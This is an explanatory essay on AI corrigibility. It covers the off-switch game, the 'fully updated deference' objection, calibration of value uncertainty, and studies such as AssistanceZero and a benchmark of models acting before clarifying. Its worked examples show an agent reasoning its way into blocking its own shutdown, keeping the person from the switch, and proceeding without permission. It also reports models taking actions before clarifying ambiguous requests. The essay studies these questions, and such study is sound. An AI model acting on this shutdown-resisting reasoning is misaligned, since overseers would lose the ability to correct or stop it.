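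### From one booking to the off switch

The standard statement of the objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment. It concerns an agent with several candidate utility functions, where no single outcome is nearly the best for all of them.

For example, suppose Robbie plans a year of travel for Harriet and thinks she is equally likely to prefer beaches, museums or mountains. The best plan for her actual taste is worth 100 to her, a plan for a different taste is worth 0, and a mixed plan is worth an amount proportional to the share that suits her. Robbie starts booking beaches, and Harriet reaches for the off switch. Robbie concludes that she doesn't prefer beaches, which leaves museums and mountains at 50% each. Any plan it makes from those two, mixed or not, is worth 50 on average. If it lets her switch it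 off, she will plan the year herself. Her plan will suit her taste, but she is a worse planner than Robbie, so it is worth only 60. That is still more than 50, so Robbie prefers to be switched off.

So far, the example supports deference, and the case gets stronger as the number of possible tastes grows. If ten were still possible, Robbie's guess would be worth 10, and Harriet's own choice would only have to be worth slightly more than that for deference to be better.

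But Robbie can also keep her away from the switch, watch her until it knows what she likes, and then plan the year. This is worth 100 minus the loss from watching, so Robbie prefers it to being switched off if that loss is below 40. Adding more candidates doesn't change this unless they make the loss much larger, because Robbie can still expect 100 from learning the right one.

This can affect Robbie's choice before it has learned anything. Suppose it needs a month of watching, during which Harriet doesn't travel, so the plan it ends up with is worth about 92. Robbie is now as unsure as the argument for deference requires, but it still does better by blocking the switch today, because 92 is more than 60. Robbie can predict that in a month it will know more and have no use for Harriet's veto, even though a Bayesian agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move. If it expected to become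 surer of mountains, it would be surer already.

Put as a series of steps, the objection runs:

1. Deferring is attractive only if the agent believes that people's choices serve the utility function it is trying to maximise.
2. If their choices do serve that function, they are evidence about it, so the agent can learn it by watching people.
3. An agent that has learned all it can expects to do better by acting on what it knows than people would do without it.
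4. Shutdown would prevent the agent from getting that far.
5. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

If Harriet does like mountains, Robbie's resistance gives her 92 instead of 60. But suppose she wanted to spend the year at home, which was not on Robbie's list. Robbie would make the same calculation and settle on whichever of museums and mountains fits her behaviour better, giving her 0 instead of 60.

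Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a harsher example. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but it isn't sure what that colour is. It therefore seems to have a reason to let people switch it off, since they would go on to fill the universe with things they like, probably in the right colour. So the AI asks people their favourite colour. Once they say red, it no longer needs them and loses that reason to let them switch it off.

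### Why the agent's ignorance can't be made to last

A designer might try to stop the agent from ever becoming fully updated by having it believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about their values, but according to Arbital this would also remove the agent's reason to defer. If Harriet's answers were unrelated to what a booking is worth to her, she would be like the faulty fuse that cuts Robbie's power at random, and Robbie would do better to bypass her.

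The agent might instead believe that Harriet's behaviour is ambiguous between the remaining candidates. Suppose she always goes to Innsbruck, which has both museums and mountains, so Robbie can't tell which she goes there for. Innsbruck is a good choice whichever she likes, and a better planner can probably find somewhere even better for both. Robbie then doesn't need to learn which she likes or let her decide.

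A third possibility is a doubt that no observation could settle, such as whether Harriet's enjoyment during a trip matters more than her memories of it. Robbie can't learn anything about that question from Harriet's objection, so it gains nothing by waiting for her answer. Like any agent that can't learn more, it acts on the average of the candidate utility functions, and Arbital concludes that it has the same reasons to resist shutdown as an agent with a fixed utility function. It would also resist changes to its learning rule, as Soares and colleagues had argued.

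### Russell's answer

Alexander sent his post to Russell and Yudkowsky and published their replies to each other. Russell mainly argues that the agent starts from a weak prior and converges only gradually, so while it can still learn, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that the agent stops exploring once it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain, and that because it foresees this, it will protect itself now.

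Russell then applies the off-switch game to the agent's plan to keep observing, which the agent would announce like any other plan. He sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example because the agent is using scarce resources or blocking train tracks, the agent has a reason to ask first.

This holds if the human never errs. Suppose Robbie plans to read the reviews, which lowers the payoff by 1, and then book only if Harriet would like the hotel. By Robbie's estimate, the worst that can happen is a wasted search. The plan is worth 17 without permission and about 17.4 if Harriet can veto it and never errs, since she would prevent some useless searches. But if she errs more than about 2.3% of the time, her mistaken vetoes lose more value than she saves by preventing those searches, so Robbie goes ahead without asking.

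Russell's point about harm is stronger. If finding out means reading Harriet's private messages, and Robbie thinks there is a 20% chance that she would mind this as much as a loss of 40, the expected loss is 8. Robbie is then better off asking her about the hotel. Doubt about whether people accept being watched, tested or kept waiting can therefore restore some of the incentive to defer. However, Robbie can also resolve this doubt, and Russell's point is weaker for an agent that already knows what people mind.

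Russell also thinks MIRI's argument misunderstands the proposal. He says the agent could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers gave zero probability to everything else, for example by assuming that people want paperclips in one of three colours. He adds that a small error would be tolerable. If the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that gives people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than they could be unaided.

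Yudkowsky expects the error to be large. He thinks any rule that anyone now knows how to state will settle, after all the evidence worth collecting, on values so far from human ones that maximising them would destroy everything people care about. Alexander says the same reasoning applies to an AI whose utility function is 0.1% different from the human one. Russell's 0.1%, however, is a difference in results, not in the utility function. A utility function that leaves out one feature people care about can look nearly right and still produce terrible results. Designers would need to know the size of the error in results, which is hard to check before the agent acts.

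Russell and Yudkowsky agree on more than this suggests. Russell objects to Alexander's remark that learning values merely moves the problem up a level. He compares learning values to writing a square-root algorithm when asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, so finding one would be progress. But he says it would be progress towards a "sovereign", his term for an AI good enough that nobody needs to stop it. A sovereign still wouldn't let people edit its learning rule, so its designers couldn't add a line of code they had left out. Alexander doesn't pick a side, but thinks the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

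### Whether this is a separate problem

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argues that fully updated deference is a weak objection to value uncertainty because it combines two other problems. The first is that the agent's prior may give zero probability to the true human utility function, as it does in Arbital's example. Vendrov thinks any supporter of the approach would agree that the prior must include the true function. In principle, a prior could do so by giving some weight to every utility function that a computer program can express. The second problem is that reasoning with such a prior might be hopelessly slow.

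Once the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, Vendrov asks whether the agent is right that shutdown would be bad for people. If it is right, resisting serves them best, as when Robbie's 92 beats Harriet's 60. If it is wrong, it has made the kind of mistake that more capable agents should make less often. He concedes that a very capable system could still have false beliefs, because developers may select AI systems more for what they can accomplish than for how accurate their beliefs are. Keeping beliefs well calibrated could then make a system less competitive. He thinks that this competitive disadvantage and the choice of prior are the real problems, and grants that nobody has shown that either can be solved.

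The weak point in this argument is the idea that mistakes about values shrink as capability grows. A more capable Robbie that misreads Harriet's bus rides will notice more of them and become surer that she is cost-minded. Even if it discovers that taxis make her sick, it will not revise this conclusion unless its model allows for rides taken for that reason. Robbie has made no mistake by its own standards. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues more generally that the choice of prior matters little, because almost the whole problem lies in the rule for updating it. However much behavior an agent observes, it cannot infer preferences without some assumption about how the two are connected.

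Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, concludes that uncertainty alone doesn't keep an agent correctable once it has absorbed all the evidence. Designers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right values if it had unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to design, and had hoped that a correctable agent would let them do without one. Vendrov's separation of the two problems gives up the benefit they wanted from deference.

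Christiano thinks someone could still be optimistic if they expected to find a good learning procedure, or if they thought fully updated agents were a long way off. From a discussion with Russell, he understands Russell to hold something like the second view. On this view, learning human values correctly may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that people are always content for AI systems to act on the best current guess. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a brief period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. The hotel figures fit this view, because deferring stays the best policy while finding out takes a lot of effort. But designers would have to know how much effort it takes their agent, and replace its value model before that amount fell too far.

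*Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book by someone who had spent two summers at his research centre, finds a partial answer in the book. Russell wants the agent's hypotheses to include the truth, and wants the agent to be able to add features of the world it hadn't considered. The reviewer doesn't see what would then stop the agent from working out everything the person would do, drawing its conclusions, and no longer letting her correct it. This might be fine if we could be confident that her behaviour reveals her true preferences. The reviewer worries more that the approach needs many components to be right. For example, the agent has to find the person in its own model of the world, which its designers can't inspect before the agent has built it. If it learned the preferences of something slightly different, it could go badly wrong.

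### Does endless deference ask too much?

Some defenders of value learning think the objection sets an impossible standard, since no rational agent could let people change its mind forever without ever concluding that they are confused or lying. On their view, a good Bayesian agent stops listening only to people who make unreasonable demands. If people correct it only when they have good reason, it will always accept correction.

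They add that a fully updated agent could still have reason to doubt its model. Suppose Robbie has learned all it can, and Harriet then reacts to a plan with alarm that its model had given a one-in-a-billion probability. Robbie should suspect that its list of hypotheses is incomplete. If it had assigned even a one-in-a-million probability to this, and a 50% chance of such alarm if it were true, the odds would now be about 500 to 1 that the list was incomplete.

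A sensible person would probably react this way, but an agent has to be built to do so. Bayes' rule shifts probability among the hypotheses an agent started with, so Robbie can conclude that something is missing only if that was one of its original hypotheses. The hypothesis also has to imply something about what to do, because booking, dropping the idea and switching off have no expected utility under a hypothesis that implies nothing about what Harriet wants. A designer could solve this by stipulating that Harriet's choice is better than Robbie's whenever something is missing. Robbie would then defer, as long as it couldn't work out for itself what was missing.

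### The hard problem of corrigibility

The designers want to be able to shut the agent down because it may be wrong in ways it can't detect, even after considering their objections. Arbital's page on fully updated deference asks how the agent could reason this way too. It would have to believe that, if people try to shut it down, its conclusions will still be worse than theirs after it has taken in all the evidence.

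The agent tends to turn any doubt it can express as a probability into a correction. If Robbie learns that its estimates are 20 too high whenever Harriet protests, it lowers an estimate of 50 to 30 and books the hotel on that basis. If it learns that its corrections are too small, it makes them larger. Each time, it uses the doubt to improve its estimate and then trusts the result.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* calls for an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as an incomplete and possibly flawed design that someone outside is trying to fix. The agent's formula for learning values from people might be wrong in a sense that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". A sufficiently advanced agent with only ordinary uncertainty might take its programmers apart to learn everything about them, update on the results, and carry on. *Why AI Safety Requires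 Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise treats uncertainty about human utility as necessary but not enough, and requires shutdown commands to take strict priority over all other tasks.

Nobody has a formal account of this kind of self-doubt. Arbital's closest comparison is Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. You must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told you he will be waiting in whichever city you choose. As soon as you settle on one, you have a reason to prefer the other. An agent with the right self-doubt would be in a similar position about its values, since whatever it concluded would be wrong. Unlike the traveller, it could escape by shutting down and leaving the decision to people. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but it isn't clear that any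 of them yields reasoning that designers could use.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that agents in assistance games are unsure which utility function a person has but assume she has one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values can't be measured against each other. If he was right, there may be no number for how much quiet Harriet would trade for her partner's savings, and an agent looking for one would still converge on whichever number best fitted her behaviour. It could express doubt that such a number exists only by stepping outside the framework it uses to make decisions.

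The hard problem may still have a simple solution. Human values are complicated, but a disposition to defer to an outside designer might be much the same whether humans, aliens or another AI built the agent. Arbital suggests that an agent might learn this disposition by imagining that it is building its own AI and is prone to various errors, then asking how it would want that AI to behave. The result would be hard to test, because an agent that seemed corrigible while less capable than people might apply the same principle differently once it was more capable. Arbital therefore recommends using such a principle only as a second line of defence, behind specific measures such as a suspend button that the agent doesn't want to remove.

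## What calibrated uncertainty about values would be

An agent that cannot doubt its value model as a whole may still have accurate doubts within it, and the off-switch result depends on those doubts being calibrated. The statistician A. P. Dawid explains calibration with weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long run, it rains on 30% of the days to which he gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Similarly, Robbie is calibrated if Harriet wants about 70% of the hotels that Robbie thinks she is 70% likely to want.

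An agent can be badly calibrated by being too doubtful as well as too confident. If Robbie is 50% sure about every hotel and Harriet likes 90% of its suggestions, it is underconfident. Calibration differs from humility, since an agent can be ready to admit mistakes without having any particular estimate of how common they are. It also differs from accuracy. A Robbie that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time is calibrated but not much help. If Robbie is 99.9% sure and right 98% of the time, it is accurate but errs twenty times as often as it expects. When good and bad bookings matter equally, this overconfident Robbie won't defer to a Harriet who errs 1% of the time, although deferring would halve the number of mistakes.

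### Knowing where to ask

Suppose two agents each make 1,000 decisions for Harriet. Agent A is 90% sure every time. Agent B is certain on 800 decisions and 50% sure on the other 200. Both are calibrated and right 900 times, but only B can tell which decisions to ask her about.

If each decision is worth 10 when right and −10 when wrong, both agents earn 8,000 by acting alone. The table shows what happens when each can defer and does so only where it expects to gain:

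| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet is always right, but each question loses 2 | Never asks: 8,000 | Asks 200 times: 8,600 |
| Questions are free, but Harriet is wrong 15% of the time | Never asks: 8,000 | Asks 200 times: 8,700 |
| Harriet is always right, but can answer only 200 questions | Asks about any 200: 8,200 | Asks about the doubtful 200: 9,000 |

Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as his forecast every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use his forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. Statisticians call the missing quality refinement, and *The calibration question* (1984) discusses how rules for scoring forecasts split into calibration and refinement parts. One such rule averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event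 happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.05. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference is entirely due to refinement.

Machine learning researchers study a similar problem called selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer when it is unsure. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks its answers perfectly by how likely they are to be right. If the ideal system is right 90% of the time overall, it makes no mistakes when it answers only 80% of cases. B matches this, but A has to choose its 80% at random and gets a tenth of them wrong.

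Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall of real systems to five sources, including cases that nobody could predict, models too weak for the task, and poor ranking of cases by confidence. The usual way to improve calibration rescales all of a system's probabilities but keeps their order, so it barely affects the ranking. In experiments with images and text, only methods that used richer information about each case improved the ranking much.

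Rescaling can still help an agent decide whether to defer, because Δ depends on the probabilities themselves as well as their order. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure in B's clear cases and 99% sure in the doubtful ones, where it is actually right half the time. It ranks the cases perfectly, but it will never ask if each question loses 2. Rescaling the 99% to 50% would fix this. Rescaling could not help A, because its probabilities are all the same.

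### What extra doubt costs

A designer might still want an agent that doubts more than its evidence warrants, because extra doubt usually raises Δ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine the drawbacks by imagining a designer who builds a robot for a customer she hasn't met. She knows from market research how much the value of the robot's action varies among customers, and each customer will give the robot a noisy signal of what the action is worth to them. The designer can make the robot more doubtful by having it treat this signal as noisier than it is.

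In these calculations, the average value of the game is highest when the robot's belief has the same spread as the true posterior, which the robot gets by applying Bayes' rule to the market research with the real noise level. Any more spread still raises Δ but lowers the value. Reaching the same Δ also lowers the value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Extra doubt does no harm if there is only one proposal, asking itself loses nothing and Harriet never errs, because deferring is already the best choice. It does cause losses when she makes mistakes. Suppose Robbie's true posterior for a booking has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and Harriet is noisily rational with a β of 10. Under the condition given earlier, Robbie should ask only if 2 × β × |μ| < σ². Here the left side is 200 and the right side is 100, so he should book without asking. If a designer doubles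 the standard deviation, σ² becomes 400 and Robbie asks. Under the true posterior, deferring to Harriet is worth about 8.7 and booking is worth 10, so each question loses about 1.3.

Extra doubt can also make the robot ignore good evidence, which does more harm when the robot has more options. Suppose one hotel is worth 50 to Harriet, the rest are bad, and Robbie's evidence identifies the good one 80% of the time. If Robbie proposes the hotel that the evidence favours and Harriet refuses any bad one, the proposal is worth 40 on average. If Robbie treats its evidence as worthless and proposes a hotel at random, the proposal is worth 25 on average with two hotels and 5 with ten. Harriet's ability to refuse doesn't prevent this loss, because she can't approve a hotel that Robbie never proposes.

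Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. But the peak in performance is in the right place only if the market research is right. If the research might have missed some customers, extra doubt helps protect against that error. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that future work look for priors that favour deferring, particularly for high-stakes uses. Going by the examples above, extra doubt reduces performance least when the agent has few options and the human is reliable.

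### Calibrated on average

Suppose Robbie is 95% sure about each of 1,000 bookings and right about 950. In 980 of them, a mistake means a dull room and a loss of 10, and Robbie is right about 940. The other 20 are for Harriet's father, who uses a wheelchair. A mistake there means a loss of 500, and Robbie is right about only 10. Robbie is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but the 2% of bookings made for Harriet's father account for more than 90% of the total loss.

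Robbie estimates the expected loss on each of the father's bookings at 25, but it is really 250. If interrupting Harriet at work causes a loss of 30, Robbie won't ask about any of them. Robbie's slight underconfidence about the other bookings hides the errors on the father's.

One response is multicalibration, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes as calibration within selected subgroups. It would expose Robbie's problem if someone thought to check wheelchair users separately. But rare cases provide little data. An agent that is 99% sure but right only 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right, so a perfect record on 20 bookings is weak evidence that its confidence is justified.

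Calibration also depends on the cases an agent encounters. Robbie may be calibrated when Harriet travels for business but badly overconfident when she first travels with a baby. Rabanser and Papernot treat such shifts in the data as a separate source of error and recommend training methods designed for them.

*The Specification Trap* argues that a system can also change what the words for values mean. In one example, an assistant learns to get people's consent, which at the time means their explicit approval. People then come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant could still predict their approval perfectly, but approval would no longer show that they had made up their own minds.

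### Why reflection doesn't reveal overconfidence

An agent might be expected to notice that it is overconfident by examining its own beliefs. Dawid's main theorem gives a reason to doubt this. It concerns a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next. Dawid proves that such a forecaster is certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

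1. Today's forecast is the forecaster's probability of rain tomorrow given everything he knows. By his own reckoning, his error (1 or 0 for the outcome, minus the forecast) is therefore zero on average.
2. The same is true every day, whatever his earlier errors were, so he can't expect his errors to build up in either direction.
3. Over a long enough run, he therefore expects them to average out to zero. This holds for any set of days that he picks out using only what he knew the day before, such as all the days for which he forecast a 30% chance.

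Suppose that before each trip Robbie estimates what the hotel is worth to Harriet, choosing a value it thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. On 80 of 100 trips, the hotel turns out to be worth less than the estimate. By Robbie's probabilities, a result at least this lopsided had less than a one in a billion chance. Robbie still has no reason to lower its next estimate, because that estimate already takes the 80 disappointments into account. If Robbie's prior had included the possibility that its estimates run high, it would have lowered them after the first few trips and then expected the new ones to be right. In neither case would Robbie find from its own probabilities that it is overconfident now.

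Dawid found this disturbing, since no realistic forecaster is sure of his own calibration. The statistician Joseph Kadane was less worried. In a reply printed with Dawid's paper, he pointed out that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with each other. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one is coherent, even though his forecasts will soon be wrong. Kadane also doubted that anyone could have the complete set of probabilities the theorem assumes, because that would require anticipating every future discovery and how to respond to it.

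Dawid left open whether any coherent set of probabilities could correct its own calibration whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. So someone has to compare the agent's forecasts with the results and be willing to replace its model. Dawid thought this was no problem for a constructed system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users treat it as provisional and change or discard it when its predictions clearly fail. An AI agent is also a constructed system, but its users can change or discard it only if it lets them. Calibrated doubt was supposed to give the agent a reason to accept correction, but people may need to correct the agent before its doubt is calibrated.

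The theorem requires feedback, and an agent that rarely asks may get little. Suppose that Robbie makes 100 bookings on the assumption that Harriet likes quiet hotels, which it thinks is 90% likely, and hears nothing back. By its own estimate, it has a 90% chance of being right about all 100 and a 10% chance of being wrong about all 100. Robbie can therefore be sure that it won't be right 90% of the time, even though its probabilities are coherent. Many beliefs about values are like this, because one assumption about a person affects thousands of decisions. Those decisions may amount to a single test of the assumption, so a designer would have to look at many different people to find out whether the 90% was justified.

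### What to score value judgements against

Robbie needs some standard for whether a hotel was what Harriet wanted, whereas a weather forecaster can check whether it rained. Different standards can give different answers. Suppose she approves a room above a bar in the old town. A week later, short of sleep, she wishes she hadn't. A year later, after thinking about what she values in travel, she is glad she stayed there.

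Her choice at the time is the easiest standard to apply. That choice may result from a slip or misreading, so an agent calibrated against it would learn to predict her mistakes as well as what she wants. By this standard she could never be wrong, so Robbie would have no grounds for overruling her, even if she clicked the wrong button.

Harriet's later approval would reveal some of those mistakes, but Robbie can influence it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers whether AI systems should serve a person's past, present or future preferences when these differ. It finds that common practices, including those for recommender systems, are closest to objectives that reward a system for influencing people's preferences or locking them in. In its example, Alice comes to approve of what would have horrified her earlier self. Similarly, a Robbie that praised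 every hotel until Harriet agreed could be perfectly calibrated about her later approval.

Harriet's considered judgement, meaning what she would conclude with full information and plenty of time, may be closest to what people mean by their values. Designers can rarely observe it, but they could ask people to think carefully about a sample of decisions, then score the agent against their conclusions. Those conclusions might depend on how people discussed the decisions. *The Specification Trap* notes that the same choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding. It argues that no amount of data about what people choose can settle what they ought to choose. An agent could therefore be calibrated about Harriet's choices without being calibrated about what is right.

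The standard also affects whether the agent defers. Suppose Harriet's answers match what she will approve next week 95% of the time and her considered judgement 85% of the time. Agent A defers only to someone who errs less than 10% of the time. It would therefore defer to her if its designers scored it against next week's approval and overrule her if they scored it against her considered judgement, even though her answers are the same.

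### When no utility function is the true one

So far, Harriet has had a utility function that Robbie could be right or wrong about. If Isaiah Berlin was right that some values have no common measure, she may not have one. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother.

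A small improvement can distinguish such a choice from a tie. Suppose Harriet can't decide between booking a room near the venue and leaving the money in the savings she shares with her partner. If the two options were equally good, a discount of five euros would make the room better. If she still can't decide after the discount, the options were not equally good.

Wang argues that this differs from uncertainty, because the student could know exactly what would follow from each choice and still find neither better. A minority of philosophers hold that such choices are hard only because people don't know enough. If they are right, Robbie's ordinary probabilities cover these cases too. Otherwise, there is no fact about which option is better, so a 50% probability that booking is better can't be calibrated to anything. That probability might still seem calibrated if Harriet booked half the time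 when forced to choose.

Wang also argues that an agent designed to optimise cannot identify these choices. If it combines its objectives into one score, every option comes out better than, worse than or equal to every other. It could instead list the options that no other option beats on every objective. Wang describes a liver transplant study that simulated hundreds of allocation rules, made such a list, and left the choice among the listed rules to policymakers. But a list like this doesn't show whether the options on it are incommensurable, equally good, or easy for people to rank.

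Forcing people to choose between incommensurable options can make an agent less willing to defer, according to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The paper considers a rational person with two utility functions, who weighs them slightly differently each time she has to choose. Suppose a booking is worth 40 to Harriet for its convenience and −40 for its effect on the savings. The weight she gives convenience averages 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average the booking is worth 0.55 × 40 − 0.45 × 40 = 4, and she approves it about 69% of the time. If Robbie is certain of the average weight, it treats her refusals the other 31% of the time as mistakes. Δ is then about −1.2, so Robbie books without asking. Yet Harriet wavers only because her values conflict, and she would always approve the booking if both utility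 functions favoured it.

The paper's remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to have the agent keep a separate value for each utility function. One option then beats another only if it does better overall without doing worse on any function. If the human is rational, neither acting nor doing nothing ever beats deferring, even for an agent that is certain about her. This is weaker than the original result because, in Harriet's case, deferring doesn't beat booking or dropping the idea either, so Robbie has no reason to ask. The paper leaves such an agent undecided, and a designer would have to add a rule that it should ask when it can't decide.

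Such a rule would need to depend on why Harriet can't choose. Benavoli and colleagues also model a person who can't decide because the options are too similar for her to tell apart. If her indecision carries a small penalty, an agent that is certain of her utility does better by choosing for her. Robbie should probably choose without asking her when two rooms differ by a few centimetres of desk space, and ask her when the decision affects her partner's savings.

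Choices that affect several people raise a further difficulty. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) takes the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", close in value but very different in kind, and applies it to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. How to weigh the options is then a political question, so Harriet's approval alone wouldn't settle how much her partner's savings should count.

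Asking also takes time that an agent may not have. Wang notes that a self-driving car's planner has to choose a path at every moment, and *The Specification Trap* objects that referring each conflict of values to a person doesn't scale. But when there is time, a person can deliberate over a hard choice and come to prefer one option without learning any new facts, which Wang thinks AI agents will struggle to do. If Harriet does this, she had no preference for Robbie to discover before it asked her. Robbie would still have a reason to ask, because the decision is hers to make. Δ leaves that reason out because it measures only what her answer reveals about values she already has.

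## What trained systems do when unsure what people want

Robbie decides whether to ask Harriet by comparing expected utilities. Most current AI agents instead run on large language models, which developers build by training a neural network to predict text, then adjusting it until its replies and actions score well with human raters or automatic tests. Neth concedes that nothing in existing approaches, such as the transformer architecture behind these models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. He assumes that decision theory can describe AI agents in order to show that the argument for deference has gaps even under that assumption.

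Engineers can still build an agent that follows the theory, as a group including Russell has done for a video game. Ordinary training might also produce agents that ask when unsure, although nobody designed them to calculate Δ.

### An assistant that plans with its doubts

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe what they call the first scalable method. They tested it in a version of Minecraft where a player has to build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air. Only the player sees the blueprint of the house, but both the player and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them. They share one score, which rises by 1 for each correct placement or removal and falls by 1 for each wrong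 one.

There are more than 10^400 possible houses, too many for an assistant to give each one a probability, as Robbie does with Harriet's tastes. The assistant's neural network instead gives a probability for each type of block at each position, which is enough to work out what a move is worth. If the assistant is 60% sure that a stone block belongs in a certain spot, placing it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If it is 40% sure, placing it is worth −0.2 points, so waiting is better.

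The same network predicts the player's next action, estimates future rewards and suggests promising moves. A search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero uses these predictions to simulate what might happen after each move. The assistant practises with a simulated player, and training adjusts the network to better predict the actual houses and actions. These predictions score best, on average, when they give the true probabilities, so training pushes the assistant towards calibration, at least for houses like those it practises on.

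A more common form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour directly from rewards without predicting the goal separately, worked badly. Most of the assistant's early moves were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best version Laidlaw and colleagues trained this way built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158. When they removed the network's memory of earlier moves, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero, so the help came from what it had learned by watching.

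To improve the weaker method, they also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct moves. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can make the moves itself. The argument for deference assumes that the assistant and the person share a payoff, and this small change meant they no longer did.

### The simulated player

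An assistance game also needs a model of how the person behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two were agents trained to build as well as possible, one of them with randomness added to approximate noisy rationality. Both predicted real people's moves poorly and built too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst.

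Other models copied the recorded moves of five people over 18 sessions. They predicted individual moves well but built too slowly, because small errors added up. The best models combined copying with planning. The one Laidlaw and colleagues chose finished 75% of a house in ten minutes and 91% in twenty, while real people finished 80% and 95%.

This supports the earlier worry about misspecified models of behaviour. Noisy rationality is the usual assumption in the theory, but it fitted people badly even in a game where they knew exactly what they wanted.

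### Comparisons, people and corrections

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on ordinary language-model training. One predicted what the player would do next and acted when it was confident, much as autocomplete does for programmers. The other began the same way and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. All of them worked with the same simulated player:

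| Assistant | Player's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Autocomplete-style | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitating an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero because it had practised with this same player, while the imitator learned from only nine sessions with the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which a model learns to produce replies that raters prefer, because they thought raters would struggle to judge single moves in the game.

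In a study, 16 people each practised building a house, then built it four more times in random order: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to correction. In one example, it built walls that were too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and broke the rest. It treated the correction as evidence about their shared goal, as it should under the theory.

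However, the game doesn't test whether an assistant would let someone stop it. AssistanceZero never asks for approval before a move, and the player has no off switch. She can only undo mistakes afterwards, one action per misplaced block. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the practice houses, so its expectations were always roughly right. A player who wanted something quite different would have been a better test of what happens when the agent is confident and wrong.

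Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models in future work. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain by asking questions because it couldn't see the description, and fooling the simulated user wouldn't help because the judge could see it. The approach would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real ones, which mattered a great deal even in Minecraft.

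### How often language models ask

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on raters' preferences discourages models from staying uncertain about a user's goals. Such training rewards single replies that raters like, and a question usually looks less helpful than an answer. If so, we would expect ordinary language models to ask too few questions, and several recent studies suggest that they do.

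In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and other institutions tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 45 of them, the request was ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The researchers instructed every model to ask a short question instead of guessing, and counted a failure whenever a model changed anything, such as by sending an email, before clarifying the request.

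The models failed in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed least often, at 20.0%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 26.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 37.8%. Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 failed about 60% of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have all released newer models since. A model also passed if it did nothing, so the 61.2% of runs that passed may include some where the model didn't ask.

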